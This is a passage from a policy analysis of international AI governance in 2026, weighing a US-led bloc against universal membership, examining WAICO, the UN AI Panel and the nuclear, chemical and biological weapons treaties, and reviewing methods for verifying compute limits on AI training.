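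Neither figure directly measures China's distance from the frontier. Anthropic says American systems were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones in May 2026, but acknowledges that such estimates are uncertain. It also thinks Chinese developers have begun to keep their best models private. If so, the gap with China could be smaller than the open-weight gap.

As long as the frontier keeps moving, members stay four months ahead of what anyone can download, so their leverage does not run out after four months. How much leverage they have depends on what that lead is worth. In the 20-state example from the previous section, a members-only benefit had to be worth at least 7 to keep every state in the agreement. Suppose access to the best models is worth 10 to a state. If a free model four months behind provides 80 percent of that value, membership adds only 2, which is too little.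 If the free model provides 20 percent, membership adds 8, which is enough.

Early access to a model is probably worth much more for cyberdefence than for translating documents or answering customers' questions, which a company can do with a model that is a few months old. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A country with four months of early access could repair many weaknesses before attackers can download a model that finds them. So a bloc that wants to attract members should probably offer help with cyberdefence before general access to chatbots.

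Chips look like a longer-lasting source of leverage. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce 4 percent as much total computing performance as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites a study that found tighter US restrictions could leave America with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

Chinese developers have found ways around the controls, though. Anthropic, citing the Financial Times, says that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. US law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close this gap, but as of May the Senate had not passed the bill. Until the law changes, the bloc depends on the governments that host those data centres, whether or not they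 share its values.

The countries that control the supply chain also disagree about how much to deny China. Amodei supports the MATCH Act, a US bill that would further restrict the Dutch company ASML from selling chipmaking machines to Chinese customers and servicing them. The Netherlands and France strongly oppose the bill, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). ASML would lose Chinese sales, while much of the benefit of a larger American lead would go to American AI companies. Those companies or the US government could compensate ASML, but Amodei's essay does not propose this.

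### Do partners trust Washington?

A reward attracts members only if they expect to keep it. The June order against Anthropic weakened that expectation, because allied customers lost access along with everyone else. Chinese open-weight models can't be switched off from abroad, and in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, Saif Khan, a former US commerce official, predicts that much of the world will be somewhat more inclined to choose them.

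Even Britain, perhaps the closest partner in AI testing, had a dispute with the United States later in the year. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report that Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* summarizes. The institute did not receive Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) reports that the White House had dropped the request by mid-October. The dispute was short and the institute kept access to some other models, but it is some evidence against the claim that like-minded states already trust each other enough for demanding rules.

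European governments are preparing for more disputes of this kind. At a Paris conference in December, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen complained that both Washington and Beijing had limited access to advanced technology during the previous year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). Eight large European companies promised at the conference to build more of the technology at home.

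But distrust has not kept partners from joining. The EU signed the Pax Silica declaration only 13 days after the order against Anthropic. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the signature as a contribution to Europe's technological sovereignty. Governments can join an American bloc while looking for alternatives, though the alternatives are still weaker. As those alternatives improve, Washington's threat to withhold access will become less effective.

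Supporters of a bloc can reasonably reply that a partner that depends on Washington's goodwill today might be safer with written standards, since a country that met them could expect to keep its access. Lehane's comments after Évian suggest something like this. Written standards would offer that protection only if the United States accepted limits on its own discretion, such as a duty to give notice before cutting off a partner. The Évian proposals, as reported, gave the United States the leading role but did not specify what it would give up.

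### Would China cooperate from outside?

Anthropic expects a large American lead to make China easier to negotiate with on safety. A government that is far behind gains less by refusing limits, and the leader has more to offer in return. If the two countries are level, each may fear that any pause will let the other win.

China could also react by racing harder. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that is well behind keeps racing unless it fears a catastrophe much more than it wants to win. If safety rules come from a coalition that openly aims to outcompete China, Chinese officials may see them as one more way to keep China behind. Inspections would be a particular problem because they would show the coalition how advanced Chinese developers were.

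Recent events give some support to both sides. The day after the San Francisco Declaration, China's foreign ministry said it opposed closed, exclusive groupings in AI. But VOA reports that Beijing was still preparing for a summit where the two governments planned to discuss warnings about safety problems and methods for testing advanced systems. Exclusion did not end the talks, though it may have made them less productive, and the emergency channel officials discussed in September was not yet working in mid-November. Nobody can know how China would have behaved without the chip controls, and Anthropic offers no past case in which a rival accepted limits because it was falling further behind.

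Washington has not tried to deny China advanced chips entirely, either. In December 2025 it allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip, to approved Chinese customers. Real Instituto Elcano's *Pax Silica* reads the decision as a signal of a "moving gap" policy, in which the United States focuses on staying ahead at the frontier and uses sales in wider markets to pay for it. If the United States is willing to sell such chips anyway, it could ask for a specific safety commitment in return, such as prompt warnings about dangerous incidents. That would test whether China would show restraint in exchange for chip access, without waiting for it to qualify as a member.

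## What is the case for including every state?

A bloc of democracies would leave out China, which has several of the leading AI developers, and most of the countries that could suffer if a developer made a serious mistake. Jordan Ryan, a former UN official, raised this objection to Amodei's plan in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (June 2026). He supports the domestic half of the plan, in which governments could block dangerous models, but objects that the international half treats worldwide membership as a distant hope, when that goal should shape the design from the start.

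Ryan gives three reasons for very broad membership: effectiveness, verification and legitimacy. Rules that apply only within a bloc can't contain dangers that cross its borders. Inspectors need access to the places where the risks are, including those in rival countries. Governments are unlikely to cooperate with rules they had no part in writing. Only some of these reasons require including every state.

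### Can attackers move?

Ryan points out that a biological weapon designed with a model's help would threaten people whatever their government's alliances. That is true, but an agreement could also protect people in countries that hadn't joined it. If only three countries had developers whose models could help with such a weapon, an agreement among those three would protect the other 190 members of the UN.

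Universal membership matters more when attackers can work from anywhere. Chesterman (2026) suggests in *Architecture Without an Architect* that perhaps the best argument for a global regime is that people who mean harm can change or hide their location.

Suppose an agreement covers the states where 90 percent of would-be attackers live and stops every attack launched from those states, but half of those attackers move to a country outside the agreement and continue from there. The agreement then prevents only 45 percent of attacks. Adding the remaining states would prevent the other 55 percent, more than all the earlier members prevented together. If only one in ten attackers could move, the agreement would prevent 81 percent of attacks without the remaining states.

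Someone who misuses a hosted model gains little by moving to another country, but someone with a downloaded copy can work from almost any country. A state that signs the rules and never investigates anyone is as good a base for them as a state that stays out. So wide membership helps against this kind of misuse only if the poorer members also get money and training for their police and cyber agencies.

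A defender of the bloc could answer that denying chips and the best models to states outside it leaves attackers in those states with weaker tools. That works only while those models stay well ahead of open-weight ones.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the China-based World Internet Conference with a co-leader from Cambridge, also argues that no country or region can contain AI risks alone. It cites a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. The figures come from an OECD monitor that collects news stories, so some of the rise reflects greater press interest. The report sorts the incidents by type of risk, not by whether they crossed a border. The rise is evidence that AI causes more trouble than it used to, but it doesn't show that every state has to join an agreement.

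### Which places do inspectors need to see?

Supporters of a bloc of democracies would find Ryan's argument about verification the hardest to answer. Such a bloc could inspect American data centres but not Chinese ones, and a promise of restraint is of little use to Washington if it can't check whether Beijing is also showing restraint.

But this argument requires including rivals, not every state. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that the United States has almost half of the world's data centres. Counting data centres gives a small server building the same weight as a giant AI campus, so the figure probably understates how concentrated frontier training is. Inspectors would have no reason to visit Dominica every year, but they would need the right to visit countries outside the rival states when evidence pointed there, because developers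 can rent or smuggle chips. An agreement between only the United States and China could miss cases such as the reported training of Chinese models in Southeast Asia.

Ryan says Amodei's essay leaves out a counter-argument, which is that governments have tried and failed to design inspections for biological weapons. He concludes that they should start early on inspections for AI. That seems right, but a bloc could also start early, by testing inspection methods on its own data centres. When it later offered the finished methods to China, Chinese officials would have good reason to suspect equipment that only their rivals had designed, so at least some of the technical work should probably include Chinese engineers from the beginning.

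### Who should write the rules?

Ryan complains that Amodei's essay mentions the developing world only once, as a recipient of benefits that the coalition might hand out. Yet many poorer countries are especially exposed to AI risks. Their hospitals have little spare capacity for an epidemic, their power and water systems have weak cyber defences, and their economies may depend on a few digital platforms. Ryan adds that a coalition undermines its claim to democratic authority if others cannot help write its rules.

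One argument for including every state is that states comply better with rules they helped to write. This matters only when a rule requires something of them, such as tracing smuggled chips. A duty to test frontier models requires nothing of Lesotho, so Lesotho's resentment at being excluded could not weaken it. The evidence is also mixed, since some states adopted the OECD's voluntary AI recommendation without having helped to write it.

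The other idea is that people exposed to a danger deserve a say in how others manage it, whether or not the rules require anything of them. This does apply to every state. Supporters of a bloc might reply that a repressive government has a weak claim to speak for its citizens, and that Amodei would let more countries in later. But a country that joins later accepts a text others have already settled, so membership gives it less than Ryan is asking for.

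The number of states needed therefore depends on the task:

| Task | States that have to take part |
|---|---|
| Supervising agents in training and testing | Those with frontier developers |
| Checking large training runs | Those with large data centres, plus a right to visit others |
| Preventing the release of dangerous open-weight models | Any with a developer able to build one |
| Catching people who misuse a downloaded model | Every state |
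| Receiving warnings about an incident | Every state |

The first three tasks require China's participation, so a bloc of democracies would not be enough. They don't require most other states to take part, so a universal arrangement isn't necessary.

### Who has been left out?

The usual evidence of exclusion comes from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of a UN expert advisory body. The report covers seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD principles, the Council of Europe negotiations and the Bletchley Declaration. Seven states took part in all of them, while 118, mostly in the Global South, took part in none.

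The first number is less striking given that one of the seven initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, so no state outside the G7 could have taken part in all of them. The figure of 118 is more informative because it is about 61 percent of the UN's members. But it overstates how isolated those states were, since the count left out UN texts such as UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. The count also predates most of the bodies described below.

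Chesterman, who was the advisory body's principal researcher, now thinks that the distribution of power matters at least as much as the number of states present. A few companies in a few countries decide what to build, how fast, and when to release it. A seat for all 118 states would not give them control over those companies unless the companies' home governments agreed.

Okolo and Raji add that many governments would struggle to take part effectively even if they had a seat. By July 2025, only about 13 African countries had an AI strategy or draft policy. In low-income countries, 27 percent of people have internet access. A health or telecoms ministry with a handful of AI specialists can't send them to every forum.

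New members would also bring different priorities. The African Union's 2024 strategy groups AI risks under four headings: environmental harm, failures of AI systems such as bias and data leaks, structural problems such as unemployment, and threats to African values. Its concerns include electronic waste and data centres that use up scarce water. A forum that took these seriously would spend less time on rogue agents and pathogens. That is a drawback for anyone who wants limits on frontier models soon, and a reason to negotiate those limits separately, but it does not justify keeping African governments out of AI diplomacy.

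### The UN's Panel and Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies that cover every member state, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither may deal with military AI.

People often compare the Panel to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. They differ in some important ways:

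| | UN AI Panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity | 195 governments, which nominate authors |
| Main reports | A summary every year | A full assessment every five to seven years |
| Final approval | The experts | Governments, line by line for the main summary |
| Power to set rules | None | None |

The AI Panel can work faster because governments don't have to approve each sentence, but this also makes it easier for them to ignore. A government that has approved an IPCC summary can hardly dismiss the findings as foreign propaganda soon afterward.

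In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 experts by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the United States held that the UN should not govern AI. Chesterman reports that the Panel first met in July 2026. The Assembly had scheduled the first Dialogue for that month in Geneva, where the Panel's first report was due.

The Dialogue is an annual meeting where governments, companies and researchers compare approaches. Its co-chairs summarize the discussion, but the summary isn't binding. The Panel can't inspect a developer or demand its records, so it depends largely on what companies publish.

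These limits reflect what states were willing to accept. Chesterman recalls that when they discussed AI at the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024, there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything ambitious. In the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted there, states promised to bring their own digital laws into line with international law but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights.

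The Panel could still give a country such as Kenya, which has no institute for testing frontier models, an alternative to relying on claims by developers or rival governments. It can do this even if the US government disapproves, as long as enough good researchers take part.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits began with a limited guest list and have become steadily more open. All of their declarations are voluntary.

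| Summit | Signed by | Who declined |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | – |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India | The United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organizations at first, including the United States, Britain and China | – |

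The number of signatories roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while safety moved down the agenda. The Bletchley text dealt with catastrophic risks from the most capable models. Chesterman writes that many attendees thought the Paris meeting was closer to a trade show, and that India emphasized the distribution of AI's benefits.

Wider membership alone does not explain the weaker texts, because the two governments that had done most for the safety agenda, the United States and Britain, changed their own policies in the same period. Both renamed their AI safety institutes. They also had different reasons for not signing in Paris, and inviting fewer states would not have settled that disagreement. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned there against excessive regulation, while Britain complained that the text included too little about national security and how global governance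 would work in practice.

Endorsing a declaration can commit a government to very little. The US government endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but at the same summit Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told delegates, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

### Is WAICO a universal body?

China's World AI Cooperation Organization is the most ambitious attempt so far at an open body with its own treaty. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says the founding agreement commits the organization to the purposes of the UN Charter and to AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". The organization is, however, independent of the UN.

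WAICO has a Council and a Secretariat but no separate body for inspections or disputes. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, thinks it could still produce legally binding principles without negotiating another treaty, and that the UN's Panel and Dialogue might then have to take account of them. WAICO has not yet produced any such principles.

The 29 founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization include Russia, Belarus and Venezuela but also Brazil, South Africa and Kenya, according to aicentral's *China Plants The Flag*. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names eight more countries that signed at the end of July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. The organization had 38 members by mid-August. After China ratified the agreement in November, a foreign ministry spokesman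 still described the organization as under preparation. Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) reports that he said its focus was practical cooperation and training for the Global South, and that he invited more countries to join.

China presents WAICO as an answer to exclusion, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres told its launch conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarizes a Chinese institute's analysis, which contrasts WAICO with an American approach built on export controls and technology blocs. That contrast probably sounded more convincing in July 2026 than a year earlier, because Washington had just cut off foreign users' access to Anthropic's best models.

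Critics see the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) as a Chinese bloc with open membership. *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, from the Central European think tank CEIAS, argues that respecting each state's "cyber sovereignty" means, in practice, accepting state control of information. It treats Serbia's membership as a warning to Europe. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) similarly argues that China's demand for AI to stay under human control effectively means, within China, control by Communist Party bodies.

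The critics are right about who leads WAICO. Vietnam and Tanzania signed two weeks after the ceremony, so they accepted a text that was already final, as latecomers to Amodei's coalition would. Letting any state join is not enough to make an arrangement legitimate by Ryan's standard.

But unlike a bloc, WAICO does not yet withhold much from outsiders, so a state can benefit without joining. Members also don't have to give up much to join. China has promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. If only the other 37 members received them, each would get about 27 a year. Chatham House reports that China will offer the places through forums such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, many of whose members have not joined WAICO.

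The US government may do more to turn WAICO into a bloc than WAICO's own entry rule does. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, reports that in August the US government was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps. Joining WAICO would then mean giving up a place in the US camp, even though China had set no such condition.

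WAICO includes China but not the United States, the reverse of Amodei's coalition, and that gap matters for frontier risks. Its Council could still make every country safer by requiring Chinese developers to test open-weight models for dangerous capabilities before publishing them. Such a rule would be better evidence that WAICO is a serious safety body than ten more members would be, but the spokesman did not list it among the priorities.

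### Slow, weak and easy to hide behind

Opponents say universal forums take too long. If each state independently has a 99 percent chance of accepting a text, the chance that all of them accept it is about 90 percent for ten states but only about 14 percent for all 193 UN members. In practice, negotiators can amend a text to win over the last few states, which improves the odds but often weakens the rule.

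Talks on autonomous weapons have gone roughly this way. A UN expert group has met every year since 2017 and is still arguing about definitions. Chesterman adds, however, that states better able to deploy such weapons have tended to be less willing to accept even voluntary limits. A small group of the most capable states would have included the least willing ones, so it might not have done any better.

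A single state can block a decision only where the forum requires consensus. The General Assembly votes by majority, so two opponents could not stop it from appointing the AI Panel. But one of them was the United States, home to most of the leading developers. The Assembly cannot make the United States regulate companies such as OpenAI, so the country still has a practical veto under majority voting.

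Supporters can accept that early rules will be weak and hope to strengthen them later. Chesterman notes that human rights law started that way, with wide participation and shallow commitments. But it is not an encouraging example for AI, because the Universal Declaration of Human Rights dates from 1948 and the two main treaties that made its principles binding took effect in 1976. Governments that expect dangerous capabilities within a few years can't wait 28 years for binding rules.

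Some states may also join to look responsible. A government that uses AI for repression can point to its seat in a body devoted to "beneficial, safe and fair" AI. But like-minded blocs have a similar problem, since a company can sign the G7's code of conduct and ignore it because nobody checks. Screening members by their values doesn't solve that problem. Publishing who has kept which promise would help in either kind of forum.

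Ryan's proposals differ widely in how much cooperation they require from the great powers. He wants a body with legitimacy beyond any single coalition to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. The United States and China would have to let other countries block their companies' products, and neither has shown any interest in that. He also wants a General Assembly process on how to verify compliance with frontier AI rules. That process could begin without either country, but it would not get far without access to their data centres.

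His proposal to give the most exposed states a central role in setting reporting standards looks more achievable. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach by writing to an address for public tip-offs. Each state could register one office to receive such warnings, and the countries with the fewest cybersecurity staff could specify what a warning must contain for them to act on it. Every state would have to take part, but almost none would have to give anything up.

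## Which treaties open to all states could serve as a model?

Nearly every state belongs to three treaties against weapons of mass destruction, which cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. These treaties are a better guide than the AI summits to what a demanding universal arrangement might look like. The nuclear and chemical treaties provide for inspections of members' facilities, but the biological treaty does not. The number of members can't explain this difference, because it is about the same for all three.

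| | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1970 | 1997 | 1975 |
| Members | 191 | 193 | 189 |
| Bargain | Five states keep their weapons for now, and the rest get civilian technology | Every member destroys its weapons | Every member gives up its weapons |
| Outside | India, Pakistan, Israel | Israel, Egypt, North Korea | Israel, Egypt |
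| Checks | Accounting for material, with inspections | Declarations and inspections | No inspections |
| Best-known violator | North Korea, which left and built bombs | Syria, which lost its vote | Soviet Union, which paid no penalty |

### Nuclear weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) gives its members unequal duties. The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep theirs, though they promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire one. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology.

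The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks this promise with a kind of bookkeeping:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg. It should have 110 kg left. If inspectors find only 102 kg, 8 kg is missing, which the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb. Inspectors also take their own samples, seal containers and install cameras, so they don't have to trust the plant's figures. The method is less precise at large plants, where a 1 percent error on 800 kg is also 8 kg.

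The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's accounting checks detected a discrepancy in North Korea, but enforcement did not stop the country from building a bomb. In 1992 inspectors' samples suggested that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. It refused further inspections, announced in 1993 that it would leave the treaty, and then suspended its withdrawal while it negotiated with the United States. It left in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006, and UN sanctions have not persuaded it to disarm. The treaty lets any member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, so a state can build up nuclear expertise as a member and then leave.

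Iran is still a member of the nuclear nonproliferation treaty, but AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that Iran has not let inspectors into the sites the United States bombed in June 2025. The bombing may have delayed Iran's programme, but it left the IAEA knowing less about the material at those sites.

The NPT review conference failed in May 2026 for the third time in a row. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that each of the three deadlocked over a single regional issue, most recently Iran. According to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), negotiators could not agree even after removing every expression of concern about North Korea's nuclear programme from the draft. But the IAEA can inspect a reactor without a new conference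 text. An AI agreement could also keep routine inspections separate from political negotiations, so that a dispute between governments doesn't stop the inspections.

The NPT's unequal bargain would be harder to copy. India refused to join the treaty because it considered the division of states into two classes discriminatory. India would probably object for the same reason to an agreement that let American and Chinese companies keep their frontier models but limited everyone else's.

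### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the same rules for all members, including the great powers. By July 2023, members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared up to then. The treaty also restricts trade in listed chemicals with non-members, which gave countries with a chemical industry a commercial reason to join.

Each member of the Chemical Weapons Convention declares its weapons, along with civilian plants that handle more than a set amount of certain chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit and compare what they find with the declaration. The OPCW also has rules for investigating alleged attacks and for "challenge inspections", in which one member demands a short-notice visit to a suspicious site in another. No member demanded one in the treaty's first 25 years, partly because the accused state could retaliate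 with a demand of its own.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed more than 1,000 people, according to the United States. Infobae's *Siria comenzó a destruir armas químicas del régimen de Bashar al Asad* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States pressed Syria to join, and that Washington and its allies were threatening air strikes. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, which left the country in 2014 to be destroyed.

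But the declaration was incomplete. Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* reports that the OPCW later established that government forces had used sarin and chlorine as weapons. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, eight years after it joined. Inspectors lacked the access they needed until the government fell in December 2024. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, and in August they verified the destruction of 42 empty aerial bombs. Nineteen of the 26 problems with Syria's original declaration remain open.

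The members still don't agree on what happened. In September 2026, Russia's ambassador told the UN Security Council that he had "reasonable doubts" about the findings against Syria's former government, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026).

Supporters of the Chemical Weapons Convention can fairly point to the removal of 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents from Syria during its civil war. Critics can fairly reply that inspecting declared sites reveals little about undeclared ones, and that Syria, backed by Russia, lost only its vote when it broke the rules. Inspections under an AI agreement would have the same weakness if a state declared nine data centres and hid a tenth.

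In one respect the chemical treaty is a closer model for AI than the nuclear one. Its inspectors spend much of their time in private factories that make legal products, where they have to look for banned activity without learning trade secrets. Data centre inspectors would face much the same task.

### Biological weapons

Prior (2026) points out in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* that the Biological Weapons Convention has no independent body to inspect its members. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where five states have a veto. Russia was the first to complain, in 2022, when it accused the United States and Ukraine of running weapons laboratories. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation.

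The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Western governments learned how large the programme was from a scientist who defected in 1989, and Russia's president admitted to it in 1992.

Members spent more than six years trying to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The draft protocol of 2001 would have required them to declare certain laboratories and production plants and accept visits to some of them. It also provided for investigations when a member suspected a violation. On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats but would expose the secrets of American biodefence programmes and drug companies. The negotiations collapsed, and no government has revived the text. Ryan mentioned this failure as a warning for AI.

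The American objection had some merit. A laboratory can grow a large amount of a pathogen from one vial, so an inspector can infer almost nothing about closing stock from opening stock, and the nuclear bookkeeping equation is useless. The same equipment can make vaccines or weapons. But visits could have made cheating riskier and more expensive, and most of the negotiating governments wanted to go on. The treaty lacks inspections partly because biology is hard to inspect and partly because a powerful member, the United States, refused them.

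AI adds to the strain on the Biological Weapons Convention. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, includes AI-enabled risks among the threats the treaty now has to cover.

### What could an AI inspector count?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, records two common objections to an AI agency modeled on the IAEA. The first is that software is diffuse and changes quickly, while nuclear material is tangible. The second is that governments do not agree on the danger of AI as they did on the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

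*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) answers that the key states already agree that frontier AI could threaten national security. That is true, but they are still far from letting in each other's inspectors. The objection about software has a better answer, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips. Chips are tangible, only a few companies can make the best ones, and large numbers of them need a lot of electricity and cooling.

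*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspector's job into checking that a state's declared computing was what the state claimed and checking that the state did no large-scale computing in secret. Combined with other proposals, this gives roughly five steps.

1. **Count the chips.** Manufacturers record the serial number and buyer of each advanced chip. The chip can also help to confirm its location by answering a coded message from a server whose position inspectors know. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than about 1,000 km away.
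2. **Look for hidden data centres.** Intelligence agencies compare chip sales with satellite pictures, heat readings and other clues. IFP compares this to the way they track nuclear material in support of the IAEA.
3. **Declare the work.** The operator of each data centre states what its chips did. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require this and would also let inspectors limit how fast chips exchange data. Large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while a finished model can answer a customer's question on a few chips.
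4. **Check the declaration.** Inspectors read power meters, record the data that passes between chips, or re-run part of the work to see whether they get the declared result.
5. **Test the model.** Once inspectors know which model came out of a run, they can check that the developer tested it for dangerous abilities as the rules require.

Re-running a small sample can catch a large violation. Suppose a data centre divides its record into blocks of work and inspectors re-run 1 percent of the blocks at random. If the operator has falsified 500 blocks, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent. If it has falsified only 20, the chance is 18 percent. This assumes that re-running a false block always exposes it, which is optimistic because AI chips don't always produce the same result twice.

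### Which checks have researchers tested?

Most tests so far have covered one part of the fourth step, which is telling from the outside whether a chip is training a model or running a finished one. An agreement that limited large training runs but allowed ordinary AI services would need this.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of the chip running 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. During training, a chip regularly updates the model's parameters, which leaves a distinctive pattern in its power use. Their software distinguished training, ordinary use and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. When they disguised training as ordinary use, an improved version of the software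 still detected most of it, and the disguises made training considerably slower.

This is a promising result from a small test. The largest model had 21 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model probably has, and a government would try harder to hide a training run than two researchers did. At 97 percent accuracy, about 30 in every 1,000 readings would be wrong, so inspectors would have to take many readings before they accused anyone.

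Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used measurements that chips already report about themselves. Of their 93 training workloads, 59 were disguised. This method requires no new equipment, but as Gargiulo and Kulp point out, the operator controls the software that reports the measurements and could falsify them. An external probe avoids that problem, but someone has to install and guard it.

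Metering a whole building would be cheaper than putting a probe on every chip, but less informative. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that other kinds of load can look like training in power readings, so an unusual reading would justify questions or a site visit but wouldn't prove a violation.

Other tools have not been built yet. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose devices on every data cable that enters or leaves a data centre. The devices would store a short mathematical fingerprint of everything that passes through. An inspector could later ask for the original data and check that it matches the fingerprint. The aim is to stop the results of an undeclared run from leaving unnoticed. The team thinks a few engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

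No published test has covered a full-size data centre whose operator was trying to cheat. IFP says that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people work on this kind of verification. It suggests a contest in which teams receive small clusters of chips, agree to mock limits and win prizes for breaking those limits undetected. It also wants a pilot data centre that inspectors could verify completely.

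Researchers disagree about how well governments could check compliance with AI agreements today. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think states could probably verify many agreements even very soon, given enough political will and some cooperation from the countries under inspection. Baker and colleagues expect technical checks to be easy to evade until much more research is done, and in the near term have more hope for whistleblowers, staff interviews and spying. IFP warns that an agreement today would probably depend on intrusive inspections or shutting down data centres.

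These views are compatible. Governments could now verify a crude agreement, such as a complete halt at named data centres, because inspectors can see whether a building is drawing power. They can't yet verify an agreement that stops only dangerous training, and few would accept the crude version unless they were already very frightened.

### How long does a compute threshold last?

Many proposals apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. California's frontier AI law, for example, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose a developer wants to finish a training run of that size in 90 days, on chips that each deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in practice. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so one chip performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in that time, and the developer needs about 32,000 chips. If each chip with its cooling and other equipment uses 1.4 kilowatts,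 the run draws 45 megawatts, which would be hard to hide.

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less compute. If training efficiency triples every year, the same result takes one-ninth of the compute after two years. IFP thinks efficiency may be rising at least tenfold a year, so the table shows both rates.

| Years from now | Chips needed if efficiency triples yearly | Chips needed if it rises tenfold yearly |
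|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 10,700 | 3,200 |
| 2 | 3,600 | 320 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 32 |

After two years at the slower rate, a developer needs about 3,600 chips and 5 megawatts. The run uses 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a law with a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP no longer applies to it, although the model is just as capable. With faster chips, the developer would need even fewer of them.

Governments could lower the threshold every year, but each cut would bring in more developers and more data centres. Eventually the checks would also stop working. Baker and colleagues designed theirs for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and the example falls below 1,000 chips during the fourth year at the slower rate, or the second year at the faster rate.

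A compute threshold is therefore useful mainly as an early warning. The first developer to reach a new capability usually needs a very large and visible training run, so inspectors can insist on tests before anyone else has a similar model. Two or three years later, many others may be able to build one without crossing the threshold, so governments would have to use the time in between to prepare.

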